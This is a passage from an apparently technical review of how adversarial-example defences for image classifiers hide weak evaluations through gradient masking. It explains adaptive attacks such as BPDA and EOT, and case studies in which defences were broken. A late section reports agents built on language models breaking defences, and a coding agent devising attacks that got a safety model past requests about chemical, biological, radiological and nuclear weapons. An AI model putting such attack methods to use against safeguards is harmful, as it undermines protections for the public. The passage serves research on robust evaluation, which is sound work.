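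The second network fails a check at 8/255, where SPSA did two points better than PGD, although Gomes did not consider the network masked. At 16/255, PGD did seven points better. All of the SPSA scores that Gomes reports are whole percentages, so the test may have used only 100 images, in which case the two-point difference is two images.

Feature Scatter comes close to passing as well, since SPSA beat PGD by only half a point, but AutoAttack cut its accuracy to 39%. Its accuracy fell slowly as the budget grew, which is a better clue. Under PGD, doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered its accuracy by six points and Adversarial Interpolation's by 3.5, while the nine other published defences that Gomes tested lost between 26 and 34 points. Checking only that accuracy went down would have missed this.

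The black-box comparisons are especially easy to pass by accident, because PGD beats a gradient-free attack more convincingly when the evaluator puts less effort into that attack. AutoAttack gives Square Attack 5,000 queries per image, whereas Carlini and colleagues say that black-box attacks needing more than 100,000 queries are not unusual. Gradient-free attacks also generally did badly against randomised networks when Carlini and colleagues wrote, and many fail if the network thresholds its scores. Attacks that use only the predicted label, such as the Boundary Attack, avoid the thresholding problem but need many more queries.

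A transfer attack depends just as heavily on the network that supplies the examples. Carlini and colleagues recommend one as similar as possible to the defended network, trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to a standard classifier, the classifier without those layers is a good choice. They also suggest using an adversarially trained network, attacking several networks at once, and choosing examples that the source network misclassifies with high confidence. Examples transferred from an unrelated network will probably fail, which makes the defence appear to pass the check.

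One remedy is to test the comparison attack on an undefended network of the same design as well. If the transferred examples fail to fool the defended network, that is some evidence against gradient masking, but only if they do fool the undefended one.

### A spiking object detector

In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) relied partly on a failed transfer attack to argue that a network's gradients were informative. They attacked four object detectors built from spiking neurons, which fire when an internal voltage crosses a threshold. On one of these, EMS-YOLO, ten-step PGD at 8/255 reduced mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, from 0.528 to 0.042. The detector still made 71% as many detections as before, but nearly all of them were wrong.

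Although 100-step APGD is a stronger attack than ten-step PGD, it reduced the accuracy score by slightly less, 89.4% compared with 92.0%. Kang and Baek recognised this as a possible sign of masking but gave three reasons for rejecting that explanation.

Their best reason is that longer attacks removed more detections. The attack minimises the detector's total confidence in the objects it reports, so it is designed to remove detections, not to reduce accuracy. APGD removed 89% of detections, compared with 29% for ten-step PGD.

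The transfer evidence is weaker. Perturbations made on other detectors had little effect on EMS-YOLO, whereas transferred examples often do more damage than direct ones when gradients are masked. But perturbations made on EMS-YOLO had little effect on the other detectors either. The detectors may be too different for transfer to work, in which case the test would have given the same result with or without masking. Kang and Baek summarise the transfer results with an index that subtracts the percentage of detections lost from the percentage of accuracy lost, so a value near zero could mean either no damage or equal damage to both.

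Kang and Baek's third reason comes from adding a term to the attack's loss that pushes the neurons' voltages away from their normal values. The term increased the drop in accuracy on EMS-YOLO from 92.0% to 94.4% and made almost no difference on the other three detectors. This suggests that the gradients carry some information about the voltages, but the extra drop is only about 0.013 on the accuracy scale, while accuracy on unaltered images varied by up to 0.03 between runs. Kang and Baek reduced the effect of this variation by comparing each attack with the baseline from its own run.

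Another of Kang and Baek's results suggests that ten-step PGD was working badly. The attack removed 75% of detections at 2/255, 72% at 4/255 and only 29% at 8/255. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a good attack should do at least as well at the larger budget. An attack with a different loss function removed 69% of detections at 8/255, again more than PGD with its usual loss. PGD's poor performance could be due to misleading gradients or just to the step size, which they set to a quarter of the budget.

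The collapse in accuracy is real in any case, and Kang and Baek do not present EMS-YOLO as robust. They attribute the surviving detections to how the detector computes rather than to a poorly optimised attack, but this explanation remains uncertain. They acknowledge that they used no query-based attacks and did not run the full AutoAttack.

### Plotting the loss and measuring its slope

An evaluator can also plot the loss surface around an image, which shows how the loss changes along one or two directions. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient for several networks. It rose quickly and stayed high for an undefended network, and rose much less for a robust one. For masked networks, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell, so FGSM's single step could pass over the peak.

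Such plots can reveal an odd surface, but they show only the directions and distances that the evaluator picks. Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used one to argue that their defence, DRIFT, does not mask gradients. DRIFT passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, and then to an ordinary classifier. They trained the filters to have gradients that point in different directions, and included adversarial examples in the training, so DRIFT is not an attack-free defence.

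The paper's plot shows a smooth, nearly flat surface over two random directions, extending 3/255 along each. If those directions have length 1, as the paper's word "orthonormal" implies, the plot reaches an L2 distance of only about 0.012 from the image along each axis. In a standard 224 × 224 colour image, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 4/255 can move an L2 distance of up to about 6.1, roughly 500 times as far. Almost any surface looks flat at the plot's scale, and two random directions are unlikely to point towards an adversarial example.

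#### Finite differences

Guesmi and Shafique also compared the gradient with slopes measured from the loss itself. For a direction v of length 1 and a small step η, the two sides of this formula should nearly agree:

v · ∇ₓL(x) ≈ ( L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv) ) / 2η

The right-hand side, called a finite difference, needs only two values of the loss, so it can reveal an error in the code that computes the gradient. It can also reveal a non-differentiable step if η is large enough.

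The toy classifier that rounds its input to two decimals shows why the size of η matters. At x = 0.52, points 0.001 away in either direction still round to 0.52, so the finite difference is zero. This matches the zero gradient, and the classifier passes the check. With a step of 0.01, the points round to 0.51 and 0.53, the finite difference is no longer zero, and the classifier fails. A network whose loss has rounded to exactly zero could pass at both step sizes. A network with a sharply curved loss could also pass if η is small, because its gradient is correct at the image, even though it is useless a short distance away.

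For DRIFT with a vision transformer on ImageNet, Guesmi and Shafique measured the mismatch in ten random directions per image, with η at 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they took as evidence of informative gradients. But the slopes in those directions were probably no larger than that. The median gradient length was 1.67 and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the typical slope in a random direction is about 1.67 / √150,528, or 0.004. If the attack's gradient had been replaced with zeros, the mismatch would have been about the same size.

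The mismatch doesn't show that the gradients are masked either. With η at 0.0001, a slope of 0.004 changes the loss by less than a millionth between the two points, which is close to the limit of 32-bit precision. Measuring along the gradient would have been more informative, because the expected slope there is 1.67, so an error of 0.005 would be negligible.

Another of their experiments shows that the attack used for the main results, which averages the gradient over five runs per step, had not converged. On the same transformer at 4/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 57.6% with five runs to 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with 20. Guesmi and Shafique say the gains from more averaging level off at small budgets but remain considerable at larger ones. The transformer's robust accuracy at 4/255 is therefore at most 38.6%, and more averaging might lower it further.

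#### Scores based on gradient direction

Gomes proposed replacing pass-or-fail checks with scores that measure how severe the masking is. One of the two best scores was the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations for the same image. At 8/255, it was 0.72 for a network trained on PGD examples and 0.07 for one trained on FGSM examples with a large budget. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation scored 0.48 and 0.45, while the other published defences scored between 0.65 and 0.77.

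The score takes little compute to calculate and was low for the two suspicious defences, but an ordinary ResNet-18 also scored only 0.06, so a low score doesn't distinguish a masked network from one with no defence. Gomes also notes that the scores depend on the architecture, so they need to be compared with those of a robust network of the same design.

Durgule (2026) found a case where a similar measure seems misleading. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* reports training small networks on pictures of clothing, using PGD examples with a budget of either 0.1 or 0.2, and comparing the gradients at successive steps of an attack with a budget of 0.1. Early in the attack, the average cosine similarity was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. But when the attack budget was 0.2, the network trained at 0.2 kept 68% accuracy and the other only 8%.

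Steady gradient directions may therefore be a poor guide to robustness. But Durgule measured robustness only with PGD, using 20 steps and three restarts, so the same unsteady gradients could have made the 68% too high. A stronger attack would help settle this.

Durgule also argues that loss curves are a poor guide, because the two networks had similar curves despite the 60-point gap. This comparison is less convincing, since the curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the networks had almost the same robust accuracy (73% and 75%) and one would expect similar curves.

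### Testing the attack instead of the network

None of these checks shows whether a failed attack could have succeeded. A more direct approach is to run the attack on a network known to have adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking the network with the defence removed, or testing a new attack on a deliberately weakened network. For a randomised defence, they suggest fixing the random choices first, because an attack that fails even then is probably broken.

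Lindqvist's targeted Carlini–Wagner attack and the L2 attack that Zou and colleagues used, both described earlier, fail this control because they left undefended networks with much of their accuracy.

#### Indicators of failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) looks for problems in the record of the attack. It divides them into loss-landscape failures, where the network's gradients mislead the attack, and attack-optimisation failures, where the attack's search is at fault. It gives a measurable indicator and a suggested fix for each failure.

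One easily overlooked failure is that an attack finds an adversarial example but doesn't return it. Suppose PGD takes ten steps on a picture of a cat, and the network classifies the image as a dog after the seventh step but as a cat again after the tenth. Many attacks return only the last image, so the evaluation records the network as robust. The indicator for this failure is 1 if it happened and 0 otherwise. The fix is to keep any adversarial example found along the way.

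At the time, the standard PGD code in the four most widely used Python attack libraries had this problem. AutoAttack had a related problem that affects transfer tests. When it finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image. An evaluator who passes its output to a second network therefore tests that network partly on unaltered images, which makes the transfer attack look weaker than it is.

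#### Planting an adversarial example

An attack can work on an undefended network and still fail on the defended one because of the defence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) therefore proposes a test that keeps most of the defended network. In outline, it works like this:

1. Take a test image and choose an altered version of it within the budget.
2. Keep the defended network's layers but replace the last one, which turns its internal features into class scores. Train the new layer to give one answer for the original image and its close neighbours, and another for the altered version.
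3. Run the attack on the modified network with the same settings as in the evaluation.

The modified network has an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that doesn't find one has missed it. Repeating the test on many images gives a success rate. An attack with a low rate has probably missed adversarial examples on the original network too.

The test could have exposed weak evaluations in 11 of 13 peer-reviewed defences that other researchers later broke. This is good evidence that it catches bad attacks, though it would have missed the problem in the other two cases. Because all 13 defences were already known to be broken, the figure doesn't measure how often the test would reject an adequate attack.

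*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* presents passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. The planted example may be easier to find than the real ones. Replacing the last layer could also remove the cause of the masking, for instance if that layer produces very large logits. The standard version of the test assumes the last layer is linear. The test can be adapted to defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs, but a classifier that compares an image with its nearest training examples would need a different test.

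### Automatic detection

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tries to automate the search for masking. AUTO-ART is an open-source testing framework that screens a network before running expensive attacks. Its detector uses three signals and reports masking when at least two exceed a threshold:

- the average L2 length of the loss gradient, with a threshold of 0.1
- the difference between the results of white-box and black-box attacks, with a threshold of 0.15
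- how much the gradient changes when a little noise is added to the image, with a threshold of 0.1

Talluri reports that the screening detected about 11 of 12 set-ups known to have masked gradients (92%). Gradient length alone detected 75%, and the full system without it detected 67%. However, Talluri chose the gradient-length threshold to reach a detection rate of at least 92% on known masked set-ups, apparently the same 12, so the result is not an independent test. The detection rate also does not show how often the system would wrongly flag a network without masked gradients.

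The gradient-length check may raise false alarms. Talluri also screened ten robust CIFAR-10 networks from a public leaderboard, and two exceeded the threshold. Talluri cites the two networks' lower robust accuracy as support for flagging them, but a network can be less robust without masking its gradients. One of the two was Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, which Gomes had already tested and found no sign of masking. Its accuracy was 49.5% under PGD and 42.5% under AutoAttack, a gap similar to that of several other sound networks.

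Gomes also measured average gradient length, apparently on a different scale from Talluri, and reports 0.011 for this network where Talluri reports 0.14. An undefended ResNet-18 had gradients 23 times as long as this network's. A threshold low enough to flag the Wong network would therefore probably flag the ResNet-18 too, even though the ResNet-18's gradients are informative enough for PGD to reduce its accuracy to 0%.

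The detector could also miss the simplest kind of masking, in which a saturated network's gradient is exactly zero. The gradient's length is then zero, and a little noise usually won't change the gradient, so the only remaining signal is the difference between white-box and black-box attacks. The detector needs more than one signal to report masking, so it might pass a ballot classifier like the one Mahmood and colleagues trained only on clear marks.

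## Attacks adapted to the defence

A check or a detector can suggest that an attack missed adversarial examples, but finding them usually takes an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used two general methods that researchers have reused many times since. One supplies a gradient where the defence has none, and the other averages out the defence's randomness.

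### Supplying a missing gradient

If a defence applies a step g to the image and passes the result to a classifier h, then by the chain rule the gradient of the loss has the derivative of g as a factor. When g rounds or compresses the image, that derivative is zero or undefined, so the gradient is useless for an attack.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real g when it computes the network's output. When it works backwards to get the gradient, it uses the derivative of a smooth function instead. Many of these steps return nearly the same image, so the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

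∇ₓ L(h(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(h(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

This is enough to defeat the toy classifier that rounds its input to two decimals. BPDA ignores the rounding on the backward pass. The approximate gradient shows that the loss rises as the rounded value falls, so BPDA moves the input from 0.52 to 0.49. The classifier, still rounding its input, then classifies it as "dark". The adversarial example is genuine even though the gradient was approximate, because the attack tested it on the unmodified defence.

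*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) used BPDA on pictures of web-shop pages intended for AI agents. With JPEG compression, which involves no training, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who used BPDA to get through it. The samples were small, but the confidence intervals (28–52% and 2–17%) don't overlap.

### Averaging over random choices

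Against a defence that makes random choices r each time it runs, the attacker wants a perturbation that raises the average loss. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates the gradient of that average from N independent draws:

∇ₓ E[ L(f(x, r), y) ] ≈ (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(x, rₙ), y), summing over n = 1, …, N

The number of draws matters because PGD under an L∞ budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the true average slope for one pixel value is 0.1, and single draws follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the right sign 54% of the time, the average of 100 draws 84% of the time, and the average of 400 draws about 98% of the time. Each draw needs its own backward pass, so evaluators are tempted to use too few.

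Averaging even a few draws can make an attack more effective. In the web-shop tests, Gaussian noise had kept accuracy at 39.6%, but an attack that averaged two draws per step reduced it to 12.1%.

Averaging can also help against a defence with no randomness. The k-winners-take-all defence sets all but the k largest activations in each layer to zero, so the network's output jumps when a small change to the image alters which activations are kept. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated a smoothed gradient from the network's outputs at 20,000 slightly altered copies of each image. After 100 PGD steps, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack had left a network of this type with 18.5% accuracy. The network had also been adversarially trained, and adding k-winners-take-all made it less robust than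 it would have been with adversarial training alone.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

One defence appeared to match the best adversarially trained networks without training on adversarial examples. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 on CIFAR images. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, they reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. By their account, the CIFAR-10 result was comparable with the top three published models, and the CIFAR-100 result was five points above the previous best. Adding light adversarial training raised the scores to 78% and 51%.

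The network does not receive the image itself. It receives a stack of noisy copies at four resolutions: 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. For each resolution dᵢ,

xᵢ = enlarge( shrink(x, dᵢ) + noise ) + noise

The defence also shifts each copy by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small involuntary movements of the human eye. They give the noise strength as 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that is a standard deviation, it is about three times the largest change the attacker may make.

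The defence also attaches a linear classifier to each of several layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan observed that when a perturbation makes a network classify a dog as a car, the features in its intermediate layers remain mostly dog-like. Fooling several layers at once should therefore be harder than fooling the final layer alone.

A procedure called CrossMax then combines the layers' scores. With a plain average, an attacker could push one layer's score so high that it outweighs all the others. CrossMax limits this in three steps:

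1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the k-th highest remaining score across the layers. The class with the highest result wins.

The released code uses the third-highest score. The example below has only three layers, so it uses the middle score. In this example, an attack on a picture of a cat has completely fooled layer C.

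| | Cat, raw score | Dog, raw score | Cat, after steps 1 and 2 | Dog, after steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer B | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Layer C | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 8.7 | | |
| Middle score | | | 0 | −1 |

The average gives "dog", while CrossMax gives "cat".

Picking out one score also interferes with gradient attacks. In the example, the final dog score depends only on layer B, so its gradient carries no information about layers A and C. If a small step changes the order of the scores, the final score may come from another layer, and the gradient then changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noted that this forces the attacker to keep chasing whichever layer currently sets the score.

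#### Recognisable attack images

The reported robustness was easier to believe because attacks on the network produced recognisable pictures. For example, an attack that started from a blank image and aimed for the class "cat" produced cat-like features when there was no limit on how much it could change the image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that a model will be robust if the attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

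Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* why this looked like evidence against masking. The attack had evidently optimised its target, at least when it could make large changes, which is hard to do with useless gradients. Earlier research also found that the gradients of robust networks tend to resemble features people recognise.

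An attack with no limit on perturbation size can take large steps past small bumps in the loss surface, while an attack limited to 8/255 has to find a way between them. Recognisable gradients also don't prove that a network is robust, even though robust networks have them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves generated recognisable images from ordinary pretrained classifiers by building the perturbation as a sum of changes at several resolutions. The pictures may therefore be due more to the use of several resolutions than to robustness.

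#### The re-evaluation

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its released code. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 61.8% under AutoAttack, which agrees with the results published alongside the code. The 72% came from a larger model that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released.

A plot of the loss around an image showed enormous spikes. When Zhang and colleagues held the random choices constant, the surface became much smoother but still had a large local minimum. Averaging over many draws gave a stable overall shape with small spikes. They also ran the test from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, which plants adversarial examples for an attack to find. The original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time.

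They then built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives accuracy at 8/255, averaged over ten runs on 100 images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + more averaging, more steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
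| Separate attack based on APGD | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| Best of both | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Plain PGD was already a stronger attack than AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps averaged out some of the noise. The largest drop in accuracy came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average while making the adversarial examples, then testing them on the full defence. Many of these examples still worked, which they should not have done if CrossMax had been making the network robust, so CrossMax had only been making existing adversarial examples harder to find.

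The last stage used up to 100 random draws per step and a loss computed from the logits. The APGD attack also used the version without CrossMax and 100 draws per step. It began with three times the permitted budget, to find promising directions more easily, and gradually shrank the perturbation to the permitted size. For the "best of both" figure, an image counts as robust only if both attacks failed on it.

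With 100 images, sampling error is about three percentage points, so the gap between 11.3% and 10.9% could easily be chance. The drop from 61.8% is far too large for that. The remaining 11% could reflect a small amount of real robustness or adversarial examples that both attacks missed.

Leaving adversarial examples out of training could not have prevented this masking, because CrossMax is a fixed rule with nothing to train and the noise is also part of the design.

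#### A bug in the attack

The first version of the re-evaluation contained a serious error. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage applied the 8/255 limit to changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After k stages, a pixel value could have changed by k × 8/255. Some perturbations were ten times the permitted size, or almost a third of the pixel range. Fort discovered the error. Zhang and colleagues corrected the results and added results from a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein.

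Robust accuracy is an upper bound only if the adversarial examples are valid. An attack that exceeds its budget makes a defence look worse than it is. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images from the corrected PGD attack to disk and used a separate script to test them against the original images and the original defence. Running this check doesn't require understanding how the attack works.

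### When AutoAttack fails

AutoAttack overstated the accuracy of Ensemble Everything Everywhere by about 50 percentage points. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) produced an even larger gap with simpler components. They put a small denoising network in front of a classifier and trained only this front end. The front end is fully differentiable and has a shortcut that carries the image through, a design that normally helps gradients flow.

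Boytsov and colleagues trained the front end on adversarial examples generated with PGD, using a very small learning rate (around 10⁻⁶) for at most one pass through the data. The front end hardly altered the images, and the classifier kept its usual accuracy, but PGD almost stopped working. The study is therefore evidence that training on a multi-step attack can also mask gradients, at least when most of the weights are fixed, but it is not direct evidence about training on clean images.

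The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for ResNet-18 classifiers trained in the ordinary way, with and without front ends. Each random ensemble has three networks and uses a randomly chosen one for each query.

| Network | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 91 | 0 | 1 | – |
| One classifier with a front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Random ensemble | 92 | 2 | 76 | – |
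| Random ensemble with front ends | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |

Square Attack easily defeats the single masked network, and PGD easily defeats the random ensemble without front ends. Square Attack is probably less effective against ensembles because it compares scores from successive queries, which may come from different networks. An ensemble with front ends resists both attacks, but BPDA defeats it by treating each front end as the identity function.

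Boytsov and colleagues got their most extreme result by adding front ends to classifiers already adversarially trained with a small budget. A random ensemble of three of these models kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best model on the public leaderboard scored 71.1%. The ensemble's accuracy fell to 18.2% on adversarial examples made on the classifiers without their front ends.

AutoAttack warns users when it detects a randomised network, though Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss. The version it recommends uses EOT but contains only gradient attacks. Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack to that version, and the combination still failed.

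Randomness alone did not cause the problem. Another experiment used a random ensemble of three adversarially trained networks with different architectures and no front ends. The networks averaged 30% accuracy under PGD when attacked one at a time. The ensemble had 64% accuracy under PGD, but 29% under AutoAttack with EOT.

The standard checks would have revealed gradient masking in the front ends. Accuracy fell unusually slowly as the budget grew, and it did not reach zero even at a budget of 1, the largest possible.

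### Thirteen published defences

Evaluators can also tailor an attack to a specific defence and still choose a poor one. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen such defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of all published defences would fail, but they reported every defence they selected.

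Designers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had attacked every component at once, which made the search needlessly hard. One defence combined four loss terms for each class and then rejected inputs with unusual scores. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one term had much influence on the answer, so they attacked that term. To get past the rejection step, they matched the altered image's scores to those of a normal image from another class. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1%.

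Another defence detected adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking how much the logits changed. Some standard attacks produce examples that are more sensitive to noise than a normal image and others produce less sensitive ones, so the detector caught both. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered an image until its logits matched those of a normal image from a different class. This cut accuracy to 17%, and adding expectation over transformation (EOT) cut it to 0%.

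Some evaluations used a loss that was a poor measure of whether the attack had succeeded. Even maximising such a loss perfectly might not change the network's answer, so extra steps and restarts would not help. In other cases, a better loss was enough to break the defence. One defence trained its network to place each class near a fixed target point, and an attack with a loss based on the distance to those points reduced accuracy to under 0.5%.

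A few of the original results should have raised suspicion even without a new attack. One ensemble reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 5% at a budget of 0.031.

Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, although designers often claim that the combination makes a defence work better. If the defence weakens the attack used in training, the network trains on poor adversarial examples and doesn't learn to resist stronger ones.

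None of the thirteen attacks needed a new technique, but no single attack would have worked on every defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence.

Few approaches have withstood this kind of testing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists adversarial training and certified defences based on random noise, and notes that both have serious drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues give a similar list, which leaves out the gradient and curvature penalties that have withstood AutoAttack. AutoAttack's record on other defences is a reason to test those penalties with adaptive attacks too.

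### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image to drown out any perturbation, then uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise in many small steps. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. The diffusion model learns what natural images look like, so its training needs no adversarial examples. In theory, its output looks like a natural image whatever the attacker did.

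*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) argues that earlier evaluations made this defence look much stronger than it is. Computing a gradient through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so researchers had used approximations or code that recomputes each step when needed. The paper reports faults in every earlier implementation that used recomputation. Rounding errors made some code use slightly different time steps on the forward and backward passes. Some versions of the defence use the original image to steer the denoising, and existing code omitted this dependence from the gradient. Earlier evaluations had also used too few draws for EOT, whereas *DiffBreak* used up to 128 per step.

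They report that, with correct gradients, standard AutoAttack did much better than earlier attacks designed specifically for diffusion purification. They also prove a theorem about why the defence's theoretical basis fails. A gradient attack on the whole system can steer the diffusion model into producing an image that the classifier gets wrong, so it doesn't need to evade the purifier.

The other problem was that researchers had tested each finished adversarial example on a single random purification. Kassis and colleagues purified each example several times and counted the attack as successful if any attempt led to a wrong answer. This represents an attacker who can keep resubmitting an image. Under this rule, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%.

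Some of that drop comes from the stricter rule. If an image has a 20% chance of fooling the classifier each time, the classifier withstands one attempt 80% of the time but ten independent attempts only 11% of the time. The rule suits a login system that allows retries, but it makes the figure hard to compare with results for defences that have no randomness.

Taking a majority vote over several purified copies restored part of the robustness. Kassis and colleagues defeated this version too, reducing its accuracy to about 0% with smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels. They contrast these changes with norm-bounded attacks, so the result may not apply to the usual L∞ budget.

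### Can language models break defences?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason weak evaluations get published. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language models could do this work unaided. They searched 612,495 papers for adversarial-example defences with public code and got 46 of the defences running, which gave 51 real-world implementations. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which reimplements published ideas in short, clear code.

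The model receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half its original value. Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100% on this measure, because the benchmark includes adversarially trained networks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, kept just over half its accuracy under AutoAttack.

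Carlini and colleagues split the task into four stages and recorded how many of the 51 real-world defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through at each one:

- It got the defence to run as a function from image to class scores for 31.
- It made that function differentiable for 22.
- It ran a working FGSM attack on 13.
- It ran a working PGD attack on 11.

Masked gradients caused many of the later failures. In one case, the model wrapped a non-differentiable step in a block and gave it an invented gradient based on the sum of the pixels. This was a form of BPDA, but the substitute gradient, though no longer zero, didn't lead to adversarial examples. When PGD could take steps but made no progress, the model never found the fix. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version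 doesn't have.

Results on individual defences varied widely. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network from 85.0% to 2.0%. The best attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere reduced accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%, a much smaller drop than Zhang and colleagues achieved by hand.

The newest published scores appear in a later version of the benchmark paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

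| Attacker | Course defences broken | Real-world defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Opus 4 was only slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the course defences but broke more than twice as many real-world ones. These scores are from mid-2025 and probably understate what an agent could do now, because the models of late 2026 are much more capable.

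Agents have since developed new attacks. In *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent repeatedly modified existing attacks on language models and tested the results. Its best new algorithm got past a safety model on up to 40% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with at most 10% for existing methods. The agent was searching for stronger general attacks rather than studying one unusual defence, but the result casts doubt on the 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

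## Oscillator networks trained on clean images: an unsettled case

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on the oscillator network described in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. The paper reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, above the 73.71% and 75.28% it quotes for two leading adversarially trained networks. The attacks differed, so the paper presents those figures as context rather than a direct comparison. In its own tests, a transfer attack was more effective than the white-box attack that produced the 76.63% figure.

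### Neurons as rotating vectors

The Kuramoto model, from physics, describes how a group of oscillators can fall into step, as fireflies do when they flash together. Each oscillator i has an angle θᵢ that changes at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is oscillator i's natural speed. Oscillators i and j tend to align if Jᵢⱼ is positive and to point in opposite directions if it is negative.

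Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, built neural networks from a version of this model. An ordinary artificial neuron outputs a single number. Theirs holds a vector xᵢ with N entries and a length of 1, which rotates as the network runs. Each update has three steps:

1. Add up the influences on the oscillator to get a pull, yᵢ = cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ. The term cᵢ comes from the image or from an earlier layer.
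2. Keep only the part of the pull at right angles to the oscillator, and add the oscillator's natural rotation: Δxᵢ = Ωᵢxᵢ + yᵢ − ⟨yᵢ, xᵢ⟩xᵢ.
3. Move the oscillator by γΔxᵢ and rescale it to length 1.

Training sets the connections J, the rotations Ω and the step size γ. The main CIFAR-10 network has three blocks with three updates each. After each block, a readout computes the lengths of weighted sums of the oscillators. These lengths depend only on the oscillators' directions relative to one another, and they supply the cᵢ terms for the next block.

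The oscillators start in random directions, so the same image can get different scores on different runs, and gradient attacks need EOT. The main network classified 88.91% of unaltered images correctly and kept 58.91% accuracy under AutoAttack with EOT at 8/255. A version with an attention layer in its last block scored 91.23% on unaltered images and 51.56% under the attack. A network with the same layout but ordinary convolutions instead of oscillators scored 0% under attack.

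Miyato and colleagues describe their oscillator networks as "robust by design, even when trained on only clean examples". The training used no attacks, but it included distorted copies of the images, a common way to improve robustness to noise and blur. To test how much noise tolerance could explain the networks' robustness, they trained ResNets on images with added Gaussian noise. The best of these kept 25.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 64.9% for an oscillator network with similar clean accuracy. Noise tolerance could therefore account for some real robustness, but the other 39 points come either from something particular to oscillators or from the attack being weaker against them.

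They also show adversarial examples made with a budget of 64/255, which they describe as interpretable. Ensemble Everything Everywhere produced recognisable attack images too, but better attacks reduced its accuracy to 11%.

### Predictive pretraining

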